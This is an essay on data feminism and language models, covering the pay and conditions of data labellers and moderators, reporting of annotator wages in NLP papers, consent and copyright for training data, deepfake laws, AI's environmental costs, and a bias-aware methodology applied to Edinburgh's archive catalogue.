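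Developers who keep using web-scale data can still document part of it. A random sample of 1,000 pages has a 95% chance of including at least one example of anything found on 0.3% of pages. It would almost certainly miss something found on one page in a million, such as the child abuse images in LAION's collection, which researchers had to search for specifically. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a huge collection of web text that Google had filtered for training language models. They found many patents and US military web pages, as well as machine-written text. Google's filter removed any page containing a word on a blocklist, and they found that it had disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups.

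## Making the labour behind datasets visible

Google made C4 by filtering web text that other people had written. The seventh principle asks researchers to find out who did such work and to make it visible "so that it can be recognized and valued". This wording implies that people who see the work will credit it or pay for it better. In the book's seventh chapter, *Show Your Work*, D'Ignazio and Klein give many examples of hidden work but less evidence that making it visible has this effect.

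### Unpaid, uncredited and low-ranked work

The chapter draws on Wages for Housework, a campaign that the International Feminist Collective launched in the early 1970s. Its members argued that society undervalued cooking, cleaning and child-rearing because this work was unpaid, even though paid workers could not have done their jobs without it. Angela Davis, the activist and scholar, objected that Black women in the United States had long done housework in other people's homes for poor pay. Her objection also applies to the seventh principle, because employers can see the work and still pay poorly for it.

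D'Ignazio and Klein find similar work behind data. The Ship Map, an animation of the world's merchant voyages in 2012, relied on 75 researchers at a shipping-data company who assembled and checked the records, though the public usually hears only about the designers and academics. Andrew Norman Wilson's 2011 film showed that the people who scanned library books at Google had ID cards that kept them out of most of the campus. GitHub, a website where programmers write code together, charts team members' contributions but leaves out project managers, designers and the people who support users, which can make them look idle.

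Data sometimes preserve traces of the people who made them. The historian Benjamin Schmidt plotted the publication date of each book in the Library of Congress catalogue against the year someone entered its record, and found lines at the publication dates 1800 and 1900. Schmidt inferred that cataloguers had entered the first year of the century when they did not know a book's date. A model trained on the uncorrected catalogue would overestimate how many books were published in those two years.

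Klein and D'Ignazio argue that curating, labelling and documenting data are skilled work and part of the science, as analysis and modelling are. In their view, analysis and modelling are ranked above this work along lines of gender, race and colonial history, with the best-paid jobs in rich countries and the labelling in poor ones.

### Who works on a language model

The largest group behind a language model is the people who wrote its training text. Developers paid few of them. The proposed principle of consent covers whether developers should have asked their permission. Unpaid writing takes spare time, which some people have more of than others. In surveys, 84% to 91.5% of Wikipedia's contributors were men, and D'Ignazio and Klein cite a study of 29 countries in which women spent more than twice as long on household tasks as men.

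After a model's first round of training, paid annotators write sample answers and rank the model's attempts, so that developers can train it to give answers like the preferred ones. Content moderators remove violent or abusive material from websites, and their decisions often become training data for automatic filters. As chatbots have improved, companies have also hired specialists in subjects such as biology to write and judge harder examples.

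AI companies rarely employ these people directly. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a 2026 study for the research group SOMO, Silva traced at least 30 intermediaries that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some are outsourcing companies with offices and staff, and others are platforms that pay freelancers by the task. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used.

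Most of what is known about pay therefore comes from journalists and the workers. The table combines Silva's study with three other sources. *Gruelling low paid human work behind generative AI curtain* is an October 2025 AFP report published by CTV News. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers, and *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, by Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025), surveyed 81 workers.

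| Workers | Place | Reported pay | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers | Kenya | About $200 a month for men, $170 for women | Outsourcing companies and platforms | WageIndicator |
| A labeller on five platforms | Colombia | 5 to 25 cents a task | Paid by the task | CTV News |
| Content moderators | Mostly Kenya | $251 to $500 a month for 34 of 56 | 42 of 63 had contracts of a year or less; seven had none | Pidoux and colleagues |
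| Raters of Google's AI | United States | $14.50 an hour, up from $10 | Hired through Appen until Google ended the contract in 2024 | Silva |
| Specialists in biology, coding or Malay | Online | $30 to $50 an hour | Advertised by Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary | CTV News |

Neither survey is representative. WageIndicator ran its survey during mass layoffs. Pidoux and colleagues recruited through a union's network, and 83% of their respondents were out of work, which means much of the pay they reported came from past jobs. Even so, the results are bleak. Of the 56 moderators and labellers who gave their pay, 47 had earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. The paper counts only 42 because it leaves out five people who earned less than $100. Twenty-seven of 61 had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 38 of 62 worked more than eight.

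After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But only two in ten of the men, and none of the women, earned enough to cover living costs and work expenses such as internet access and power. The women also did an average of 20 unpaid hours a month.

A specialist on $30 an hour earns in seven hours what the average man in the Kenyan survey earned in a month. Much of the gap between specialists and other labellers probably exists because few people can write a hard biology problem, which makes specialists harder to replace. The skill this work requires also supports Klein and D'Ignazio's point that labelling isn't inherently unskilled. But scarce skill doesn't explain differences between countries. Silva cites a survey by Fairwork, a research project on platform work, which found that crowdworkers in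 poorer countries had substantially worse conditions than those in richer ones, even when they did the same tasks for the same client equally well.

### What followed the ChatGPT investigation

In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan employees of Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, had earned less than $2 an hour classifying disturbing material to help train ChatGPT. Klein and D'Ignazio wrongly describe these workers as screening the chatbot's responses "in real-time", when their labels were used for training. According to WeeTracker's *OpenAI Paid Sama $12 An Hour Per Worker*, OpenAI paid Sama about six times what the workers received, so publishing that rate alone could have misled readers about wages.

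Workers then organized. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, described moderators for Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT who demanded that the companies address the harm the work had done them. Some formed the African Content Moderators Union. A group of 184 moderators sued over their dismissal and working conditions, and a Kenyan court ruled that Meta could be held liable alongside Sama. In 2026 another 30 former moderators sued both companies for 3.6 billion shillings, alleging trauma and exploitation (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

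Labellers organized separately. They wanted a trade union but found it difficult to start one in Kenya, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, so they founded the Data Labelers Association in early 2025. It gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, and had about 1,100 by June 2026. Its president, Joan Kinyua, says in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that people who discussed "platform workers" usually meant delivery riders and Uber drivers, not labellers.

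Some of these workers now do research. Five members of the moderators' union co-authored Pidoux and colleagues' paper. They adjusted the wage brackets in the questionnaire to local salaries, distributed the questionnaire and helped interpret the results. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) describes how moderators obtained employment records from their companies using European data protection law, which lets people request the data an organization holds on them. The law applied because the companies transferred personal data to Europe. The study covers only four cases, but its evidence comes from the employers' own documents, which makes it harder to dismiss as complaints from disgruntled former staff.

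### What papers report about annotators

A research paper can state who labelled the data, how the team recruited, trained and credited them, what they earned per hour, how long the work took, what instructions they followed, and what support they had if the material was disturbing. *Rethinking Annotation* (2022), a study from South Korea, is a good model for pay. The researchers timed a small pilot and set the rate for each session above the national minimum wage. They also paid participants 10,000 won for the hour they spent watching an orientation video and reading the instructions.

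The NeurIPS conference asks authors whether their papers include the full instructions given to workers and details of their pay. Its guidelines call for at least the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector", which could mean the worker's country or the researcher's. In response, *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) reports paying two raters £9 an hour. The answer doesn't include the country where they lived, which matters because £9 is well below Britain's minimum wage for adults.

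Reporting on crowdwork used to be very poor. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) examined machine learning papers in social computing and found that none of those that used crowdworkers mentioned pay. In language research, *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) found that 122 of 703 papers with crowdworkers (17%) discussed payment, and only 14 mentioned ethics board approval or exemption.

The most thorough study, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. For a separate set of papers, people settled on labels after discussion, and the model matched these labels about as often as two human readers matched each other.

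| Share of annotation tasks | 2018–21 | 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing reported about pay | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| An exact sum reported | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Instructions released | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Training of annotators described | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Annotators recruited by crowdsourcing | 46.7% | 25.0% |

The improvement is real, but an "exact sum" may be a payment per task or a total budget, so papers gave an hourly wage for fewer than a third of the tasks. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear effect from the reporting checklist that language conferences introduced in 2022. Reporting was already improving before then and improved more slowly afterwards. Papers reported less when people were rating a model's output than when they were building a dataset, even though such ratings often support a paper's main claim.

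Companies can also become less specific about their data workers. In 2022 Anthropic described the crowdworkers who rated its early models as all based in the United States, 68% White, and mostly university-educated. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) shows that for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic described the tasks but referred to the employers only as "several data work platforms". Anthropic did tell AFP that it requires its subcontractors to pay labellers at least $16 an hour.

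### From pay per item to pay per hour

A reader can convert a payment per item into an hourly wage by multiplying it by 3,600 and dividing by the number of seconds an item takes. For *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024), researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, an average of 30.3 cents per research abstract to label its sentences. A biomedical expert took 96 seconds to label one abstract, so the estimated wage was 0.303 × 3,600 ÷ 96, or $11.36 an hour.

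The time a task takes matters as much as its price, and an expert's speed may not be typical. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, Mechanical Turk workers took a median of 78 seconds per abstract, while a careful reader might need 150 seconds. Workers also spend unpaid time looking for tasks. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting crowd work, cites a report that workers do 18 minutes of unpaid work for every paid hour, so the last column divides the wage by 1.3.

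| Seconds per abstract | Hourly wage while labelling | Hourly wage including unpaid time |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | $13.98 | $10.76 |
| 96 | $11.36 | $8.74 |
| 150 | $7.27 | $5.59 |

The slowest worker barely earns the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour while labelling, and falls well short of it when search time is included. A paper should therefore report the median time its own annotators took, and preferably the spread, because some may earn far less than the average wage.

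Total cost is a poor substitute for workers' pay because it can include platform fees. The researchers spent $16.94, including Amazon's 40% fee, to have 40 people label each abstract. That is about 42 cents per label, or $15.88 an hour at the expert's speed, of which the workers received $11.36.

### Does visibility raise pay?

The studies of reporting count what papers disclose, not what annotators earn, so they cannot show how disclosure affects pay. Teams that pay well also have more reason to publish their rates. A conference could test whether disclosure raises pay by telling a random half of its authors, before they hire annotators, that they must publish the hourly wage, and then comparing what the two halves paid.

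Most evidence that visibility helps comes from campaigns. The Google raters at Appen won their rise from $10 to $14.50 after complaining and organizing with the Alphabet Workers Union. Appen told Silva that it has since set rates that give everyone at least the local minimum wage. CloudFactory, an outsourcing company, now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects in Kenya, which WageIndicator links to the Data Labelers Association's publicity. Some companies' AI teams have also tried changing annotators' pay and offering mental health support, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026).

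The Google raters also illustrate the danger. About a year after their pay rise, Google ended its contract with Appen, citing efficiency. In September 2025 GlobalLogic, another contractor on Google's AI, fired almost 250 people after several had complained about pay and conditions. In Barcelona, the contractor Telus cut 2,062 moderators' jobs in 2025 when its work for Meta ended. According to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026), more than half of them had started legal action over alleged pay discrimination, and a small union is now asking a court to cancel the redundancies as retaliation. The timing is suspicious but does not prove retaliation, and the main unions had agreed to the redundancy package.

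Sama is the hardest case to interpret. In April 2026 it announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after Meta ended its contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). In November it told creditors that it was liquidating and cited the lawsuits against it (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). Sama has an interest in blaming the people who sued it, and losing a client as large as Meta could have been a major cause of the liquidation. Either way, workers lost their jobs, and those with claims against Sama may now depend on the ruling that Meta can be held liable.

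In most of these cases, the publicity focused on a contractor that depended on a few clients, who could switch to another contractor. Appen, for example, got about 30% of its revenue from Google. Disclosure is likely to work better when it also names the client, because the client can't escape criticism by changing contractors. This is a good reason to ask AI companies, and not only their contractors, to publish who does their data work and on what terms.

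Workers have tried to make their employers' conduct visible. In 2008 the researcher Lilly Irani and collaborators built Turkopticon, a website where Mechanical Turk workers could anonymously report low pay and other unfair treatment, and check an employer before accepting a task. The site relied on unpaid moderators, who gave up in 2018, saying they were burned out.

Visibility can harm workers when managers use it to monitor them. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* describes testimony that moderators could lose money for missing performance targets even when the content was hard to judge. The Decoder reports that Kenyan labellers working for Chinese AI companies each process up to 26,000 videos a day, about one a second over an eight-hour shift, and that their rankings appear daily in WhatsApp groups.

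Describing annotators in detail can also expose them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues hold up as a model a 2023 paper that reports the ages, genders, languages and ethnicities of its 14 annotators, who were mostly Indonesian and included one person from Flores and one from Sumatra. Those details help readers judge the labels, but a colleague or employer could probably work out who some of the 14 were. That is a risk for workers: of the 63 who answered Pidoux and colleagues' question about problems at work, 52 feared reprisals for speaking up and 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements.

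A team can reduce the risk of identifying individual annotators by publishing pay, hours and instructions for the whole group, merging the smallest demographic categories, and asking each annotator privately whether they want to be named. Some will want more credit than a line in the acknowledgements. The research institute DAIR wants developers to treat data workers as "knowledgeable builders of AI systems". When annotators help to write the guidelines or interpret the results, the usual academic credit is authorship.

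## The proposed principles of consent and environmental impact

In 2024 Klein and D’Ignazio raised the possibility of two more principles, on consent and environmental impact, because both problems had grown since *Data Feminism* came out in March 2020. Developers never asked permission from most of the people whose writing trains a language model, whereas annotators at least know that they are working on a dataset. The electricity and water that a model consumes can also affect people who have never used one.

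Klein and D'Ignazio left the principles of consent and environmental impact tentative. Unlike the original seven, neither has a short formal statement. On consent, they knew that many feminists consider it a poor standard, and they were still waiting for guidance on fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission. On the environment, they only named traditions that a principle might draw on.

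### Five conditions for consent

The proposed principle of consent starts from FRIES, a model of sexual consent that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organization, published in 2016. Under FRIES, consent must be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. The *Manifest-No* had already applied the model to data, rejecting systems that reduce consent to one click on the terms of service.

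Suppose a woman wrote a public blog about her illness in 2012, and a developer copied it in 2023 to train a language model.

| Condition | What happened to the blog | What would satisfy the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | The developer never asked | A request she can turn down without losing her account |
| Reversible | Deleting the blog leaves the trained model unchanged | A way to take its influence out of the model |
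| Informed | In 2012 she could not have foreseen this use | A notice saying who will train what, and why |
| Enthusiastic | Nobody knows what she would have said | A willing yes |
| Specific | She agreed to let people read her blog | Separate permission for training |

Scraping fails all five conditions, but some failures are easier to fix. A developer could ask people first and tell them what the model is for, though the dataset would be much smaller. Specific consent is harder to get because developers of general models don't know every use in advance. Enthusiasm seems the wrong test for text, because a novelist who reluctantly licenses a book for a good fee has still made a fair bargain if refusing was a real option.

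A developer could reply that the blogger published her words for anyone to read, and that people learn from what they read without asking permission. This is a reasonable defence of reading, but she had no chance to consider a commercial system that trains on millions of blogs and might answer the questions that once brought readers to hers.

### Why a model cannot easily forget

Training on the blog slightly shifts the model's internal numbers, and each later text shifts them again from where the earlier texts left them. The blog is therefore not stored in one place where a developer could find and erase it.

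Suppose a model has a single number that starts at 0, and each training text moves it halfway towards a target. The blog's target is 10, so the number moves to 5. The next text has a target of 4, so the number moves to 4.5. Without the blog, the second text would have moved it from 0 to 2. Subtracting the blog's shift of 5 from 4.5 gives −0.5 instead of 2, because the second shift depended on the first. A real model has billions of numbers and may learn from trillions of words.

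Retraining from scratch without the blog is the only certain method, but it is very expensive. A developer can reduce the cost by dividing the text into ten portions, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. One withdrawal then requires retraining only one model. But if 30 people withdraw and their texts are scattered at random, each portion has only a 4% chance of containing none of them (0.9³⁰), so nearly all ten models need retraining. Each model is also likely to perform worse because it learns from less text.

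Methods that need less computation than retraining adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the text, but it is hard to verify that they have removed every trace. A filter can stop a chatbot from repeating the blog without removing what the model learned from it. Neither approach changes copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. Developers could more realistically promise to honour withdrawals up to a published date and leave the text out of the next model. Retraining for every withdrawal would also use a great deal of electricity, so the two proposed principles can conflict.

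### Consent beyond the individual

Klein and D'Ignazio report three feminist criticisms of consent: it concentrates on individuals, is too simple, and reinforces a stereotype of men as pursuers and women as gatekeepers, which ignores queer relationships. The first criticism applies most directly to data. If the blogger's illness is hereditary, her posts also reveal something about her sister, who did not consent. A fluent speaker of te reo Māori can donate recordings, but the language belongs to other people too.

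Consent can also hide the force behind it, and the *Manifest-No* adopts the phrase "ruse of consent" for such cases. It commits its signatories to data practices developed by and for Indigenous peoples, and to the sovereignty of tribal nations.

Klein and D'Ignazio suggest "queer, collective and/or interdependent consent" without defining it, though their discussion of labour includes an example. After strikes in 2023, American screenwriters and actors won protections against the use of AI to revise scripts and to create actors' likenesses. A single screenwriter who refused these uses of AI could have lost the job, but a union could make the refusal effective.

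With collective consent, a group's leaders may agree to something that some members oppose. Requiring permission from both the group and the individual protects those members, but it also lets the group stop a willing member from contributing data. This is easier to justify for a shared language than for one person's diary.

### What the courts have decided

American copyright cases mostly concern whether developers needed permission, so a developer can win without meeting any of the FRIES conditions. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. In July 2026 another judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement, which pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated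 books* (2026). Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. The settlement compensates them for the pirated copies, but it is not consent, because it came after the training and Alsup's ruling gave them no right to refuse it.

Alsup's decision does not settle whether other developers' training is fair use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that this ruling and one about Meta from the same month both depended on the evidence in each case. The US Copyright Office had also concluded in May 2025 that some training may be fair use and some may not.

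In the first appeals court ruling, on September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had trained a competing legal search engine on thousands of Thomson Reuters' summaries of points of law (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees the court's reasoning as a threat to chatbot developers, but Madigan writes for a copyright holders' group. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case.

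Even a complete victory for copyright owners would not guarantee everyone's consent, because a book's copyright may belong to its publisher rather than its author, and the people described in the book have no copyright in their own lives.

### Sexual deepfakes

Requiring individual consent works much better when a system depicts one identifiable person. Klein and D’Ignazio's most urgent example is deepfakes, realistic AI-made images or videos of real people, which abusers use to make pornography of women without their consent. Around the end of 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

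The European Union responded by amending its AI Act. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The first three conditions match FRIES. The law replaces enthusiasm with a clear statement, which is easier to prove, and the quoted wording does not mention changing one's mind. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

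The ban covers more than apps sold for undressing people. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it also applies to a provider whose system foreseeably and repeatably produces such images without adequate safeguards, so the maker of a general chatbot can break it. In November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

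United States federal law applies mostly after an image is published. Platforms must remove an intimate image, including a deepfake, within 48 hours of a request, according to a Federal Trade Commission notice in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). Copies can spread in that time. The Justice Department has also seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The Senate has passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue, but the House had not scheduled a vote by late November, according to YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026).

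Minnesota's ban on nudification has no consent test. xAI, which develops Grok, sued to block the law on free-speech grounds, but a judge ruled against the company in September 2026, after it took almost three months to sue. Mike Masnick, who despises nudification apps, argued on Techdirt that the law is too broad because its definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and it applies whether or not the person in the image objected. A consent test would protect people who want such images of themselves as well as those who don't.

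The test still overlooks the people whose pictures were used to train the software. Software that undresses a woman in a photograph generates her body based on pictures of other people. Web collections such as LAION's contained pornography, and the people in it may never have agreed to this use. The European ban protects only the person a viewer can identify in the generated image.

### Who pays the environmental cost

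Klein and D'Ignazio argue that AI companies extract natural resources much as they extract cheap labour. Users in rich countries get most of the benefit, while people in poorer countries, who have contributed least to climate change, suffer most from it. In *Data Ecofeminism*, Valdivia (2025) cites estimates that the rich "Global North" caused 92% of excess carbon dioxide emissions, while more than 91% of deaths from climate change occurred elsewhere. These figures cover emissions from all sources, and data centres produce only a small share.

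Many data centres are in rich countries, so some of their local harms fall there. Valdivia's examples include strain on electricity supplies in Ireland and Sweden. The argument about region is therefore strongest for climate change and for mining, much of which takes place on Indigenous and peasant land.

Klein and D'Ignazio add that the effects differ by gender but give no figures. The most likely reason is unpaid work, since fetching a household's water takes longer in a drought and in many places women do it. Bina Agarwal, an economist who has studied the question in India, warned against treating women as one group, since a landowner's wife and a landless labourer don't face the same shortage.

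The argument belongs to ecofeminism, which connects the domination of women with the domination of nature. Françoise d'Eaubonne introduced the term in 1974. In the United States, the movement grew from a group of women who organized after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and more than 600 women attended its first conference the next year. Scholars such as Agarwal and Vandana Shiva criticized Western ecofeminists for neglecting colonialism and class. Klein and D'Ignazio also draw on Indigenous feminists in Latin America, who use the term *cuerpo-territorio*, or "body-territory". In this view, a body and the land that sustains it form one system, so poisoning a river is also violence against the people who live beside it. The idea joins the two proposed principles because a community's right to consent would cover its land as well as its members' bodies.

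### Data ecofeminism

Valdivia, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, took up Klein and D’Ignazio's suggestion. Her thesis is that counting carbon is not enough, and that researchers should ask who drives the growth of generative AI and whether society needs it. She proposes seven principles of her own:

1. Examine power in the climate crisis, including AI companies' contracts with oil and gas producers.
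2. Follow the supply chain from mines and chip factories to discarded hardware.
3. Publish environmental figures, and reduce them.
4. Put frugal computing first, with small models that do about as well as large ones, less stored data and longer-lasting chips.
5. Build public digital infrastructure, so that governments and universities depend less on large companies.
6. Protect shared resources, from free software to communal land.
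7. Learn from many traditions of knowledge, especially Indigenous ones, and support legal rights for rivers and other parts of nature.

Valdivia's strongest example is from Taiwan. During a drought, the government told rice farmers that it had decided to supply water first to TSMC, which makes almost 80% of the chips used to train AI. TSMC also makes chips for phones and computers, so AI accounts for only part of its water use.

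Three Mile Island is a less convincing case. In 2024 the plant's owner, Constellation Energy, announced that it would restart a reactor there and sell the electricity to Microsoft. Valdivia sees this as the return of a technology that ecofeminists opposed. But the reactor being restarted is not the one that melted down, and nuclear power emits very little carbon. Valdivia does not compare its risks with those of the coal or gas that might replace it, and her principles cover both kinds of risk without ranking them.

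The fourth principle rests on degrowth, a planned reduction in the use of energy and materials. A researcher can apply it simply by testing a small model before a large one and recording the energy each uses. Degrowth is harder to apply as a global policy, because a country with few computers may reasonably want more. The first principle implies that the richest users should cut back first.

### What is measured and what is estimated

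Klein and D'Ignazio wrote that Google used 5.6 billion gallons of water in 2023, but this was the company's figure for 2022. The table gives later figures, the first two from Google's reporting and the next two from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Valdivia cites the projections in the last two rows.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Google's data centres, 2024 | 30.8 terawatt-hours | Measured by the company |
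| Water consumed by Google, 2024 | About 8.1 billion gallons | Measured by the company |
| Electricity, all data centres, 2024 | About 415 terawatt-hours, or 1.5% of world use | Estimated |
| Electricity, all data centres, 2030 | About 945 terawatt-hours | Projected |
| Water withdrawn for AI, later this decade | 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres a year | Projected |
| Electronic waste from generative AI, 2030 | 0.4 to 2.5 million tonnes | Projected |

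None of the measured figures is for AI alone. Google meters its buildings, which also run search, email and video, so AI's share is an estimate. The two water figures are not comparable, because withdrawn water includes water that a power station returns to the river. The projections depend on assumptions about growth, so waste in 2030 could be about 150 times or almost 1,000 times the 2023 amount of 2,600 tonnes.

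Estimates can also become misleading as people repeat them. Valdivia writes that a transformer, the type of model behind chatbots, emits 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide. In a 2019 paper, Emma Strubell and colleagues gave that estimate for an automated search through thousands of model designs. They estimated that training the same large transformer once emitted about 192 pounds. Valdivia also cites a sounder figure from researchers who estimated that training one language model with 176 billion adjustable numbers and manufacturing its equipment emitted about 50 tonnes.

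Better disclosure would help. European law requires a database on data centres, but the public will see only combined totals. When Valdivia requested access, the Commission replied that the database was not yet public. Reporting only carbon could do harm, because a company can cut emissions by choosing a site or cooling system that uses more water.

### Can efficiency or useful applications offset the cost?

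Defenders of AI usually argue that each use takes less energy than it used to. Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year before. Total consumption would still rise if people sent more than 33 times as many prompts, and Google did not publish the number of prompts.

Valdivia replies with the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who argued that efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal. When something becomes cheaper to run, people may use it so much more that total consumption rises. She presents this as a rule for data centres, but it is only a possibility. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that data centres' computing work grew by about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by about 6%. More recent figures support Valdivia, since the electricity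 used by Google's data centres more than doubled between 2020 and 2024. Efficiency has probably slowed that growth but not stopped it.

A stronger defence is that AI can cut emissions elsewhere, for example by controlling heating or reducing waste in factories. The IEA estimated in 2025 that wide adoption of existing applications could save about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, compared with 300 to 500 million tonnes from data centres' electricity use. It also warned that no efforts under way at the time would ensure such adoption. Many of these savings would come from specialized systems, so they are a poor argument for every new chatbot. Valdivia also points out that oil companies use AI to find more oil.

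Even if a system does reduce emissions overall, that doesn't compensate the rice farmer who lost water. A team can therefore conclude that a system is good for the climate and still owe something to the people near its data centres or chip factories.

### Are these new principles?

The environmental principle mostly follows from the first of the original seven. Klein and D'Ignazio already discuss environmental damage there, as a harm that companies don't count against their profits, and asking who benefits and who is harmed leads directly to it. But the first principle compares groups of people, so it gives no grounds for objecting to damage that everyone shares equally, or to damage to a forest where nobody lives.

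Consent is more plausibly a new principle. The blogger might benefit from a medical chatbot and still not want her illness in its training data, and no analysis of who gains and loses would give her the right to say no. The second principle covers refusing to build a system, but that does not address her case either, because the community around a project may want it to go ahead when one person wants her own data left out.

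A separate heading might also stop busy teams from forgetting the environment, although developers on Hugging Face often skip the environmental section of their model cards.

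## Applying the principles to a language-processing project

Principles are easier to follow when a project sets aside time and tasks for them. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2020) adapts the seven principles to NLP in what it calls a bias-aware methodology. NLP researchers already had separate recommendations, such as working with other disciplines and writing data statements, but no procedure connecting them to the technical work.

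The methodology has three activities: examining power relations, explaining which bias the project studies, and applying NLP methods. A team carries them out in parallel, because what it learns in one can change the others. Havens and colleagues applied the methodology to the archive catalogue at their own university, Edinburgh, where staff describe letters, photographs, lecture notes and other items so that researchers can find them. In 2020 the team extracted descriptions from 1,231 collections, totalling 68,448 sentences and 966,763 words. Later papers cover the project's labelling, classifiers and workshop with archive staff.

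### Who has a stake in the catalogue

Examining power begins with a list of stakeholders, the people represented in the data or who use, manage or provide it. The methodology names five groups.

| Stakeholders | In the Edinburgh project | Their part in it |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers | Four academics | Ran the project |
| People who produced the data | Staff, interns and volunteers who wrote the descriptions | Current staff joined meetings and discussions |
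| Institutions that provide access | The archive and its university | The archive was the project's partner |
| People the data represent | Everyone the catalogue describes | None, as many died long ago |
| People who use the data | Visitors to the archive | The team planned to consult some |

The team then answers four questions, which Havens and colleagues adapted from Niamh Moore's work on feminist community archives. Who or what does the research include? Who or what does it exclude? How will it define knowledge? Who has agency, and who could gain power? In Edinburgh, the researchers wrote that their project included them and current staff, and excluded former staff, the people described and most visitors. They said they would treat their labelled data as one of several interpretations of gender bias. They also wrote that they had agency and that the archive's staff could gain some.

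The methodology uses participatory action research to find out what stakeholders know. In this approach, researchers and the people concerned study a situation together to change it. The researchers took one collection through the whole process as a pilot and held a group discussion with staff whose experience ranged from one year to more than 20.

This work changed the technical design. Staff had already concluded that people who do not identify as male were underrepresented in the collections, so the team chose gender bias as its subject. In group interviews, archivists said they found bias in what was missing, because the catalogue gave less information about women than about men. The existing list of gender biases that the team had started from did not cover this, so the team added a label called Omission, which became the most common of the labels that depended on social context. A team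 that had worked only from the literature would probably have built a detector for stereotypes and missed the archivists' main concern.

The methodology calls for a data biography when stakeholders are dead or out of reach. According to the Edinburgh biography, the descriptions draw on the Library of Congress Subject Headings, a standard vocabulary in which "Jews" has replaced "Jewish Question". The team planned to match dated descriptions with the standards of their time and select those likely to contain stereotypes. But dated descriptions cover only 38.5% of the archive's records, and the team eventually labelled text from the first 20% of the catalogue instead. This was simpler, but that portion may not resemble the rest.

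A data biography is also a weak substitute for talking to people. It can show who described a woman in 1910 and under which rules, but not how she would have described herself. Under the methodology, researchers should start from the lives of minoritized people, but the Edinburgh project worked mainly with the staff who control the catalogue. These staff were good partners because they were already trying to change its language, but their view of which descriptions cause harm could differ from that of a visitor who finds a grandmother in the records.

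### Defining the bias

The second activity requires a team to work with specialists to define the bias it studies, and to relate that bias to other kinds. Havens and colleagues define biased language as language that "creates or reinforces inequitable power relations among people" by restricting some people's identity and favouring others'. They expect such language to cause representational harm, which comes from how people are portrayed. A system built on it can then cause allocative harm by denying someone a resource or opportunity.

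The project's evidence of representational harm is a 2015 study in which women rated their own motivation lower on a questionnaire written with masculine forms than on a gender-neutral one. Unlike a questionnaire, which addresses the person answering it, a catalogue describes somebody else. Harm to people who read the catalogue is plausible, but the project did not measure it.

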